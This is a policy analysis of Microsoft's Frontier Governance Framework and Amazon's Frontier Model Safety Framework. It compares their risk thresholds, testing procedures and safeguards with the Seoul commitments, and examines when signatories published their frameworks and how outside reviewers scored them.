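This problem already applies to real models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is above Microsoft's medium level and at or close to its high level.

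These models do not finish every job of that length, and the framework sets no success rate, so an assessor who required consistent success might still rate them medium. None has reached critical, because AI companies still need people to steer their research.

Microsoft built none of these three models, and its framework covers the models it builds itself. Version 1 is slightly vague about this, referring to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" and to models that Microsoft's teams are optimising. In the February 2026 revision, Microsoft wrote explicitly that the framework "governs first party frontier model development".

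Microsoft puts OpenAI's models through its general reviews instead. In 2024, it reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models. Before Microsoft launched a voice feature for Copilot that October, testers ran attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both on its own and inside the product, to check for problems such as imitation of a real person's voice. These reviews are serious, but they do not rate a model from low to critical. Customers depend largely on OpenAI's framework to manage the most severe risks of the models behind Copilot.

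That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which Copilot was Microsoft's clearest example of a frontier system in February 2025. Microsoft wrote its framework mainly for its own future models.

Microsoft has since built stronger models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no rating under the framework and refers readers to the technical report for the safety evaluations. The model may not have qualified for a rating, since Microsoft AI compares it mainly with models of similar size.

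### How version 1 compares with the Seoul commitments

| Seoul paragraph | What Microsoft wrote in version 1 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Screens during and after pre-training, before release and every six months; examines only models that surpass the frontier | Mostly |
| II. Set and explain thresholds | Sets four levels for three capabilities; hardly explains how it chose them | In part |
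| III. Describe safeguards | Lists security and safety measures; leaves security for critical models unfinished | Mostly |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | Adds safeguards, tests again, seeks executive approval, pauses if the risk remains too high | In full |
| V. Keep improving | Discusses improvements every six months; contributes to industry research and standards | In full |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Names the decision-makers; provides for internal audit, board oversight and protected reporting by staff; gives no staffing or budget | Mostly |
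| VII. Be open with the public and governments | Promises to publish test information and risk ratings; makes no specific promise to governments | In part |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Involves outside experts in testing "as appropriate"; describes no outside check on the framework or on compliance | In part |

Microsoft responds best to paragraph IV, the most demanding part of the Seoul text. It never states which risks it would find "intolerable", the word used in the commitments, but its boundary between medium and high risk serves the same purpose. Its promise to pause closely follows the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. A company that wanted only to meet the deadline could have been much vaguer on these points.

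The framework meets paragraph II less fully. Microsoft says internal and external experts advised on the list of tracked capabilities, but it names none of them and does not say whether they advised on the thresholds. It also does not explain why a known biological threat becomes a high risk when the person receiving help has a STEM education, or why several days of independent work is the right boundary for autonomy. The framework gives brief illustrations, such as the discovery of unknown software flaws, but does not work through a situation in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

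The Seoul commitments invite input from the American government, but Microsoft's framework states no role for it in setting the thresholds. According to AGORA's copy of the commitments, thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements, and Microsoft cites none. These omissions don't break a firm promise, because the Seoul text says only "should" on these points, but they leave outsiders with little basis for judging the thresholds.

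Reviewers raised the same concern about the industry as a whole. The Midas Project found that companies, including Microsoft, had set vague and incomplete risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve frameworks and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to determine whether it has kept its word. This criticism applies more to Microsoft's thresholds than to its procedure, which is fairly specific about when the company tests and who decides.

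Microsoft promised to publish information on each model's abilities, limits, evaluations and risk classification, while withholding details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. This is close to the public disclosure described in paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments. Microsoft was less firm about disclosing changes to the framework. The Seoul signatories promised to announce and explain changes in their approach, whereas Microsoft said it would "where appropriate" publish updates when it adopted them.

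Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments covers the role of outsiders, but Microsoft directly addressed only their part in assessing models. For judging the framework and checking compliance, it offered general collaboration with governments and civil society, along with its own auditors and board. By 2026, it had given governments a larger part in testing through agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. These let evaluators with national security expertise test Microsoft's models and try to get past their safeguards. The agreements cover only model testing, so Microsoft still judges whether it has followed its own framework.

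## How Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework works

Amazon opened its framework with one of the company's leadership principles, "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility". Two sentences later, it described the framework as "consistent with" its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. Microsoft had made a stronger claim, that its framework "has its genesis in" the commitments, and kept that phrase in its February 2026 revision.

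"Genesis" implies a cause, whereas "consistent with" means only that two documents don't conflict. Amazon could have used the second phrase about a framework it had begun in 2023 for its own reasons. But the weaker wording is poor evidence against the summit as a cause, because corporate lawyers tend to avoid phrases that concede an obligation, and Amazon had little to gain from publicizing that an outside promise had prompted it to act. Amazon used the same wording in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*, a post from later in 2025.

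Amazon researchers Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) were later less guarded, writing in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the company published the framework "as part of the Paris AI summit". They also referred to commitments announced in Paris in 2025, confusing Paris with Seoul. Amazon staff who apply the framework evidently associate it with the summit where it was due.

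Amazon did not date the document, but the copy that Krishna and colleagues cite has a file name ending in "2-7-final-2-9". This looks like a draft of 7 February finalised on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. If so, Amazon finished about as late as Microsoft did. Amazon did not write the whole framework that week, though, because it thanked METR for feedback during the framework's development, and METR needed a draft to comment on.

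### The three thresholds

The framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", which leaves out Claude and other companies' models that Amazon sells through Bedrock. Amazon doesn't define "frontier model" and has no equivalent of Microsoft's benchmark screening or compute trigger, so it decides for itself which of its models are advanced enough to test. In October 2025, Amazon told the OECD that it was applying the framework to its Nova models.

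Amazon set one Critical Capability Threshold in each of three domains. The table paraphrases them closely and adds the nearest rating on Microsoft's scale.

| Domain | A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it can… | Nearest Microsoft rating |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Give expert-level, interactive instruction whose material uplift, beyond public research and tools, would let someone who is not a subject-matter expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | High or critical, depending on the person's background |
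| Offensive cyber operations | Give material uplift, beyond public research and tools, that would let a moderately skilled person (such as one with an undergraduate's understanding of the field) discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their development and exploitation | High |
| Automated AI research and development | Replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models, from research to deployment, where those models will pose severe risk (for instance, by speeding up work on enhanced CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods) | Critical |

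Each threshold has several conditions, and a model reaches it only by meeting all of them. The CBRN threshold, for example, requires that the model enable a novice to both produce and deploy a weapon, so a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but not dispersing it would not reach the threshold.

Amazon's threshold also leaves out help to experts, since it covers only what a non-expert could do. Microsoft would rate a model's risk as high if it gave a biologist with a PhD meaningful help in creating a new pathogen. Amazon may have assumed that a model able to help the biologist would also enable a novice to make some known weapon. That is plausible, but novices may lack the laboratory skills to use advice that an expert could follow.

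The two companies' thresholds differ most on AI research. Heron, the hypothetical office agent from the discussion of Microsoft's autonomy scale, received a high rating for finishing four-day jobs on its own. It would be far below Amazon's threshold, which requires fully automating the work of an AI laboratory.

Amazon seems to have taken much of this vocabulary from other developers and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had already used the term "Critical Capability Threshold" in its policy in mid-2024. Stelling and colleagues quote that policy, under which a model reaches one threshold if it gives "expert-level guidance" to a non-expert making a biological weapon, and another if it can replace high-level machine learning researchers. Amazon cites a Frontier Model Forum paper in its definitions of uplift and of its tests.

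### One threshold or four levels

Amazon sets a single threshold in each domain. Some other developers, including Microsoft, set incremental thresholds, such as medium, high and critical, according to how useful a model would be to an attacker, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. With a single threshold, testers have one question to answer in each domain, and they can't avoid extra safeguards by calling a high result a medium one. Outsiders can also understand the rule quickly.

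The drawback is that the framework requires nothing new as a model approaches the threshold. Microsoft's framework at least has a medium rating for models that have become somewhat useful to an attacker. Amazon can still act early voluntarily, and has done so once. It added filters to Nova 2.0 Lite after outside testers found that the model helped with planning radiological attacks, although they judged it to be below the overall CBRN threshold.

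The two companies' cyber thresholds can also classify the same model differently. Suppose a model cannot discover new software flaws but can help someone with basic programming skills exploit a publicly known flaw that many hospitals have yet to fix. With the model's help, that person could write malware that spreads through a hospital's network and shuts it down. Free models and search engines would not get them nearly as far.

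Microsoft would rate this model high because it gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled person in a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft gives developing complex malware as one example of such uplift. It would have to bring the rating down to medium before release. The model would fall below Amazon's threshold because the attacker has discovered no new vulnerability, so Amazon could release it with its ordinary safeguards. Those safeguards might well block the request, but Amazon's framework would not forbid the release if they proved weak.

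Amazon's focus on new flaws is reasonable, because defenders have no fix for a flaw that only the attacker has found. Defenders can install fixes for known flaws, but many organisations do so late. In 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

Amazon has also described the attacker inconsistently. The framework refers to a "moderately skilled actor", but Krishna and colleagues once describe the same cyber threshold as enabling "a non-expert" before returning to the original wording. If "non-expert" means someone with no training, a model would have to be considerably more helpful to reach the threshold. Readers of Amazon's test reports can't be sure which standard the testers applied.

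### From the first test to the launch decision

Amazon evaluates frontier models during training and before deployment. It first runs a maximal capability evaluation to find the limit of what a model can do in the three domains. It then runs a safeguards evaluation to test whether its added protections are adequate. The two evaluations measure different things, since a model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but still refuse to, even under heavy pressure.

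The framework lists three methods and warns that one evaluation will usually not be enough:

- Automated benchmarks pose fixed questions and score the answers without a human judge, which makes it easy to compare models. One that Amazon has used, ProtocolQA, plants an error in a laboratory procedure and asks the model for the correct fix.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model to draw out dangerous help. Amazon uses its own staff, outside firms and academics.
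- Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing resources, such as internet search.

Of these, uplift studies most closely match the wording of the CBRN and cyber thresholds. For example, Amazon might ask 100 people without laboratory training to plan the production of a toxin, half with the model and half with a search engine. If 20 people in the model group wrote a workable plan and only 5 in the other group did, the model clearly helped. Amazon would still have to decide whether the help was "material" and whether 20 successes out of 50 counted as doing the job "reliably". It has published no figure for either.

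Amazon also doesn't explain what it would do if its methods gave conflicting results, such as when a model scores very well on benchmarks but gives people little help in a trial. It says much less than Microsoft about elicitation. The term "maximal" implies a serious effort to bring out a model's full ability, but Amazon doesn't commit to fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools.

Amazon retests a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities, but it sets no regular interval like Microsoft's six months. If outsiders found a new way to make an old model more capable, Amazon's rule would not require a new test.

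When a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safety measures to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and security measures to stop attackers from stealing the weights or disabling the safeguards. Its examples of safety measures include removing risky training data, training the model to behave as intended, filtering prompts and answers, and making the model resistant to harmful retraining by customers.

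*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments" because they require a set response if a model reaches a set capability. Amazon specified the capability thresholds better than the responses. It presents its safety measures as examples of what it already does, so a reader cannot tell what it would add if a model crossed a threshold.

Amazon did, however, describe what safeguards have to achieve. Its example of adequate mitigation is "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". This avoids a problem in Microsoft's framework, which requires a team to lower a model's rating even though filters don't remove its abilities. Amazon accepts that the model will stay above the threshold and judges safeguards by whether malicious actors can still use the capability.

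The testing team reports any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the planned safeguards and how Amazon will measure their effect, and they must approve the safeguards before deployment. They also review the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on launch. The senior vice-president presumably wants the model to launch, so it helps that the chief security officer and legal counsel receive the same report. But Amazon doesn't say which senior leaders decide, or what happens if they disagree.

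Amazon promises to publish information about each frontier model's safety and security evaluation when it launches the model, for instance in a service card, its standard public description of an AI product. It also promises to revisit the framework at least once a year. Krishna and colleagues were still citing the 2025 version in late January 2026, shortly before the first year ended.

### Three pages of existing security practice

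The framework is eight pages long. The three thresholds fit on one page, while an appendix on Amazon's "foundational security practices" takes up the last three pages. The appendix describes background checks for employees, hardware tokens for logging in, data centres that keep access records for at least ten years, and a network of decoy systems used to attract and study attackers. Most of these practices protect everything on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and are not specific to frontier AI. The main text has more material of this kind.

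This material is relevant to the theft of model weights because AWS has long experience of protecting valuable data. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon the highest score of twelve companies for its measures against theft. But Amazon calls its current practices a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is still developing for models at the thresholds and beyond. The appendix does not specify how Amazon would protect those models.

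The document's proportions may also reflect how Amazon produced it. A company with a deadline could quickly assemble a security appendix from existing descriptions. Amazon had argued in 2023 that science could not yet support thresholds, and it wrote little more about them than it had to.

### How the framework compares with the Seoul commitments

| Seoul paragraph | What Amazon wrote | Answered? |
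|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Tests during training, before deployment and before major updates; sets no regular interval | Mostly |
| II. Set and explain thresholds | Sets one threshold in each of three domains; does not explain how it chose them or how it tracks a model's approach | In part |
| III. Describe safeguards | Lists safety and security measures, most of them already in use | Mostly |
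| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | Reports to senior leaders, adds safeguards, tests them and withholds deployment if they fail; makes no promise to stop development | In part |
| V. Keep improving | Describes research, work with industry bodies and a yearly review | In full |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Names who receives reports; gives no budget, audit or board role | In part |
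| VII. Be open with the public and governments | Publishes evaluation information with each launch; makes no specific promise to share fuller results with governments | In part |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Describes outside red-teaming and METR's feedback on the framework; describes no outside check on compliance | Mostly |

Amazon did better than Microsoft on paragraph VIII, since it named an outside organisation, METR, that had commented on the framework itself. METR may also count as one of the "trusted actors" whose input paragraph II recommends, although Amazon doesn't say whether METR's comments affected the thresholds. METR later reviewed test results for Nova 2.0 Lite under the AI research threshold, so it judged a model against a framework it had helped to improve. This slightly weakens its independence, but METR also knows the framework better than most outsiders could.

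Amazon's promise is firmer than paragraph VII of the Seoul text in one respect, because it ties publication to the launch. Amazon was vaguer when the OECD asked how it shares the results of its risk evaluations with governments and others. It mentioned "government engagements" without describing them.

### Does a promise not to deploy satisfy paragraph IV?

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers development as well as deployment. In the extreme case, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". When Amazon signed, AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024) led with a pledge "to kill development of new AI systems" that crossed a threshold.

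Amazon's central promise in the framework is not to deploy a model that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards. Two passages refer more narrowly to public deployment or public release. Amazon writes that the framework will "guide our model development and launch decisions", but it names no result that would make it stop training a model or using one in-house.

A promise not to develop *or* deploy normally rules out both, just as someone who promises not to drink or smoke has given up both. A lawyer might argue that it leaves the company free to choose between them, but that choice would also make little sense in the preceding sentence of paragraph IV, which makes safety a condition of continuing to "develop and deploy".

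Amazon has a better defence. In two of its three domains, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, harm occurs when an outsider gets help from the model, which can't happen if Amazon never releases the model and nobody steals it. Amazon could argue that keeping such a model in a secure laboratory holds the risk below the threshold, so paragraph IV would not require it to stop development. This reading is reasonable for those two domains, provided the security is good enough and Amazon's own staff do not misuse the model.

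The defence fails for automated AI research. A model that can replace human researchers is useful mainly to the company that owns it, and the company could use it long before offering it to customers. Such a model could speed up the creation of other dangerous models entirely inside Amazon, and neither a ban on release nor filters aimed at malicious users would prevent this. METR evidently considered internal use important. When it reviewed Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave it information that set an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its public release.

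Amazon therefore meets paragraph IV's commitment on deployment but leaves out the one on development, which matters most for the third of Amazon's thresholds. Microsoft's promise to "pause development and deployment" follows the Seoul text more closely. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Microsoft decides for itself when to pause. Stelling and colleagues gave both companies a low score, 25 percent, for their policies on pausing development.

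The omission fits Amazon's later public position. In September 2026, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that developers should release models when they are ready and safe, but did not call for the industry to slow down (Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Amazon published thresholds, as the Seoul commitments required, but applied them to the decision it already made about whether to launch each model.

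## Which signatories met the deadline, and how their frameworks were rated

If the Paris deadline led Microsoft and Amazon to publish, it should also have led other companies that had made the same promise to do so. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no safety framework when the governments announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024. By 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, six of the thirteen had published one, and five of those six appear to have done so in the last eight days.

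| Group | Signatory | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| Before Seoul | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Before Seoul | Google (DeepMind) | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Naver | AI Safety Framework | Before 3 February 2025 |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
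| Between Seoul and Paris | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Probably 6 February 2025 |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Between about 6 and 8 February 2025 |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Probably 9 or 10 February 2025 |
| Late | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by 20 February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
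| Something else | IBM | Summary of existing AI governance | By March 2025 |
| Something else | Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| Never | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | None by December 2025 |
| Joined on 7 February 2025 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 |
| Joined on 7 February 2025 | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |
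| Joined on 7 February 2025 | MiniMax, 01.AI | None | None by December 2025 |

### How firm the dates are

METR's public list of company policies appears to be in order of publication. *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, an archive entry on Longterm Wiki, includes a March 2026 copy of the list, which gives 3 February for Meta and 8 February for Microsoft. Meta's own announcement is also dated 3 February. The change log in Microsoft's framework also gives 8 February, though METR may have copied the date from there.

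Amazon's framework is undated, but its file name suggests 9 February, and METR lists it after Microsoft's framework and before xAI's draft. Amazon's researchers later linked the framework to the Paris summit. This evidence is consistent with a date of 9 or 10 February.

Microsoft and Amazon released their frameworks on the weekend of 8–9 February 2025, and the summit opened that Monday. Large companies seldom release policy documents on a weekend, so the timing is better evidence that the two were working to a deadline than anything they wrote about their motives.

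The dates for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, are inferred. METR's March 2025 link to G42's document contains a number that reads as a computer timestamp for 6 February. METR lists Cohere between G42 and Microsoft. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is listed before Meta, so it probably published before February.

Three of the original signatories are harder to classify. One is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had only a draft. The copy METR linked to has 20 February in its file name, although xAI may have posted an earlier one. Stelling and colleagues report that the final August version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft.

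IBM summarised the AI governance it already practised, and Samsung published a safety framework for models that run on a user's own device. METR does not count either document among its twelve frontier safety policies, though in March 2025 it described both as similar documents published in response to the Seoul commitments. Excluding IBM seems right, since METR found no framework for severe risks in IBM's summary. Excluding Samsung is less clear-cut, because the Seoul commitments prescribed no format.

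Magic is on METR's list but was not one of the original sixteen signatories. It published its policy more than six months before it signed the commitments, so a company could write a framework without having promised one. Nvidia published within a few weeks of signing.

### The rush in early February

The period from 21 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 lasted 265 days. Naver was the only original signatory to publish its first framework in the first 257 days. Five others published theirs in the last eight days.

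Suppose Microsoft had picked its publication date at random from the 265 days. The chance of landing in the last ten, from 1 to 10 February, would have been:

10 ÷ 265 ≈ 3.8%

If Amazon had also picked at random, without regard to Microsoft, the chance that both dates fell in those ten days would have been:

(10 ÷ 265) × (10 ÷ 265) ≈ 0.14%, or about 1 in 700

The ten-day window is somewhat arbitrary, but a wider one gives a similar answer. The chance that two random dates would both fall in the last thirty days is about 1.3 percent. If all six companies that published between the summits had done so on random dates, an average of 0.23 frameworks would fall in the last ten days, and the chance of five or more would be less than one in two million.

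The multiplication assumes that the companies chose their dates independently, which is doubtful. Microsoft and Amazon both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and the UK government's November conference had given all the signatories the same reason to prepare a draft. Each company could see that Meta had published on 3 February, and neither would have wanted to be the large American developer without a framework. If Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to publish together, only one date would have been random, and the chance would be 3.8 percent rather than 0.14 percent.

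Even the smaller figure is only the probability of these dates if the companies had chosen them at random, which nobody thinks they did. It is not the probability that the deadline had no effect. A serious rival explanation has to include another reason why the dates fell in early February.

Explanations based on each company's own models don't easily account for Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all publishing frameworks in the same eight days. The five were building different models on different schedules, so each would have needed a separate reason to publish then. A coming law could have prompted all five at once, but in that case they would more likely have published around the law's own dates.

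The calculation can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the Paris summit. Companies like to bring announcements to large international meetings, and some might have published there without having signed anything in Seoul. Every company on METR's list is a signatory, however, which is evidence against this. Stelling and colleagues name two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that neither signed nor published. If the summit alone had been enough to prompt publication, at least one non-signatory would probably have published a framework. But the comparison is imperfect, because companies that sign safety promises are presumably more willing to write frameworks anyway.

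The dates also don't show whether a company would eventually have published a framework without the commitments. If Amazon had already planned to publish one by the end of 2025, the table would look the same.

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, published on 6 February 2025, commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments but pointed out that the release was not entirely the company's choice, because Meta had committed in Seoul to identifying thresholds.

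### The companies that published nothing

Seven of the thirteen companies that needed a framework did not have a finished one by the deadline. Four of them (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) published nothing. The deadline was therefore not enough to make a signatory publish, so explaining Microsoft's and Amazon's behaviour requires explaining why it worked on them.

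Mistral's failure to publish a framework suggests most clearly that embarrassment alone does not make a company publish. Mistral is French, the summit was in Paris, and many French ministers and journalists attended. Inflection, an American start-up, did not publish either, although its statement in the UK government's Seoul press release said it looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit.

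Some of these companies may have relied on the narrow reading of the Seoul text, under which a company without a frontier model had no obligations. If so, this did them little harm, because the missing frameworks attracted far less attention than the summit did.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum met the deadline more often than other signatories. All six members among the original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had a framework by 10 February, compared with three of the other ten. The contrast remains without the three members that had published before Seoul, because the other three also met the deadline.

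Membership may matter in itself, through contact with competitors that already had frameworks. Members also tend to have large policy teams, close relations with the American and British governments, and plans to build frontier models, all of which make a framework easier to write or harder to avoid. The deadline and the companies' own model programmes may together have led to the frameworks, since a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model can more easily ignore a promise to publish a framework.

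The deadline's effect also seems to have ended soon after it passed. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December. None of the missing signatories published one in those nine months, although models improved a great deal and legislation moved forward. This supports the view that the summit had led companies to publish frameworks, and that little else was pushing the companies that could have gone either way.

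### What the companies published in time

A framework also needed thresholds to fulfil the promise. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's or Cohere's framework, but other kinds of threshold would have counted, so the two companies may still have complied. Only four of the thirteen companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) had published capability thresholds by 10 February.

METR also checked each framework for eight other elements, including protection of model weights, conditions for halting development, and a schedule for tests. In March 2025, Microsoft's and G42's frameworks contained all nine elements, Amazon's lacked only the conditions for halting development, and Cohere's contained three.

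METR recorded only whether an element was present and did not judge its quality. But Cohere's framework shows how little a company could publish and still appear on the list, and Microsoft and Amazon went well beyond that. A company that only wanted something to show in Paris could have done much less, so the deadline explains the date of these two frameworks better than it explains their contents.

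### The Midas Project's grades

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the Seoul commitments. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

The project judged more than whether a company had published a framework. Ten companies fell short, but only seven lacked a finished framework of the kind METR counts, so at least three of the ten, including Meta, must have published one. In its press release, the project did not grade Microsoft or Amazon separately or say whether either was among the ten.

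Its program manager, Jimmy Pham, said that companies should not profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they then fail to keep. This worry is reasonable for the companies that published no framework, because the Seoul announcement had listed them beside companies with real policies. It applies to Microsoft and Amazon only if their frameworks are too weak to count as keeping their promises, and a letter grade from one advocacy group is weak evidence of that. SaferAI, a research organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, provided much more detail.

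### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- Risk identification covers how a company chooses the dangers it tracks, looks for new ones, and works out step by step how a model could lead to harm.
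- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable signs would show that a model is near that level.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and later checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results for consistency.

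The overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18 percent, which was the median. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Group of criteria | Microsoft | Amazon | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
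| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 24% | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 18% | 51% |

Microsoft shared the lowest score for risk identification with Cohere and Naver. It did not explain why it tracks its three capabilities and not others, and it gave no sign of having modelled how an attacker would get from a chatbot's answer to a disaster. Stelling and colleagues also found its trigger for pausing development vague. They gave Microsoft more credit for matching its testing effort to an attacker's resources, repeating tests every six months, and protecting employees who report concerns.

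Amazon received the same total from a different mix of scores. It had a leading score of 74 percent for protection against theft, but scored zero for how often it repeats its tests, for internal audit and for board oversight. Stelling and colleagues criticised it for setting one threshold per domain without justifying that level, and for naming no outcome it wanted to prevent beyond "severe public safety risks".

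Some of this scoring is debatable. In explaining one of Amazon's marks, the study lists nuclear and radiological dangers among the risks the framework leaves out, although Amazon's CBRN threshold covers both. That criterion makes up 5 percent of the overall score, so raising Amazon's mark on it from 25 to 50 percent would add just over one point to the total. Still, the error suggests that small differences in score between companies mean little.

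A larger limitation, which the study acknowledges, is that it scored only the text of each framework. A company with good practices and a short document would score badly, and a company that broke detailed promises would score well. As an example of the second problem, the study cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share test results.

The choice of what to score can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, an earlier rating that counts other safety work as well as frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Microsoft's and Amazon's identical scores are therefore much better evidence of what the two companies have promised in writing than of how safely they develop models.

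The three companies with frameworks before Seoul averaged 29 percent in SaferAI's study, and the five that published between 3 and 10 February averaged 18 percent. This gap is consistent with companies writing less demanding policies when they have a deadline, but the early group had also had time to revise its frameworks and was training the most capable models. Google DeepMind, one of the three early companies, scored 20 percent, barely above Microsoft and Amazon. G42 scored highest in the February group, at 24 percent, but SaferAI helped write its framework, a conflict of interest disclosed in the study.

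### How far the field's youth excuses the frameworks

Critics argue that most signatories either missed the deadline or met it at the last moment with promises too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The Center for AI Policy praised Meta for publishing its framework but found "concerning omissions and ambiguities" in it.

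The usual reply to low scores is that nobody yet knows how to write these frameworks well. The AI Security Institute told signatories in 2024 that "the science of AI and AI safety is young", and Microsoft gave much the same reason for keeping its thresholds qualitative. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument. They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and write that low scores may be natural in a field that lacks aviation's decades of practice.

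That reply is strongest on risk analysis. No company has worked out how to state an acceptable probability of a catastrophe or how to derive a threshold from it, and even a framework combining the best provisions of all twelve would score only 28 percent. It would be unfair to single out Microsoft or Amazon for not solving this by February 2025.

It is weaker on the rest. A company that copied the best existing provisions would score 51 percent, nearly three times what Microsoft and Amazon scored. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had been public for months by February 2025, so Microsoft and Amazon could have copied from those, though not from the frameworks other companies were publishing that same week.

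The excuse is weakest for governance, because the necessary practices come from ordinary corporate management. An internal auditor can check whether staff ran the required tests without any advance in AI science, and a board committee can ask to see the results. Microsoft at least applied its existing internal audit to the framework, while Amazon did not mention internal audit, even though it has been a large public company for more than 25 years.

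## Whether Phi and MAI explain Microsoft's timing

Before the Seoul summit, Microsoft was already preparing to train its own large models, which gave it a separate reason to write a safety framework. On 19 March 2024, it formed a division called Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. The division took charge of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer AI products and the related model research. On 6 May, The Information reported that the division was training MAI-1, a model with about 500 billion parameters, to compete with the best models from Google and OpenAI. Microsoft endorsed the Seoul commitments on 21 May.

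OpenAI's framework did not cover Microsoft's own models, so Microsoft would have needed rules for MAI-1 even without a summit. It may have signed in Seoul because it already expected to write those rules. This explanation has some support in Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, which lists "product roadmaps" among the things the company's Office of Responsible AI considers when deciding which policies to write next.

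If this explanation is right, Microsoft should have published the framework with or shortly before a model that would receive serious scrutiny under it. Microsoft released many models around February 2025, so the prediction is testable.

### Phi was too small

Microsoft's researchers started the Phi series in June 2023 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote code. They wanted to know how far carefully chosen training data, much of it textbook-style text written by other AI models, could make up for a model's small size. Phi-2 followed that December with 2.7 billion parameters, and the smallest Phi-3 model, released in April 2024, could run on a phone. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the newest in the series when Microsoft published its framework. AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026), an Irish research lab's evaluation of Microsoft's disclosures about the model, gives the model's publication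 date as 12 December 2024.

Phi-4's developers reported training it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute was:

6 × (14 × 10^9 parameters) × (10 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

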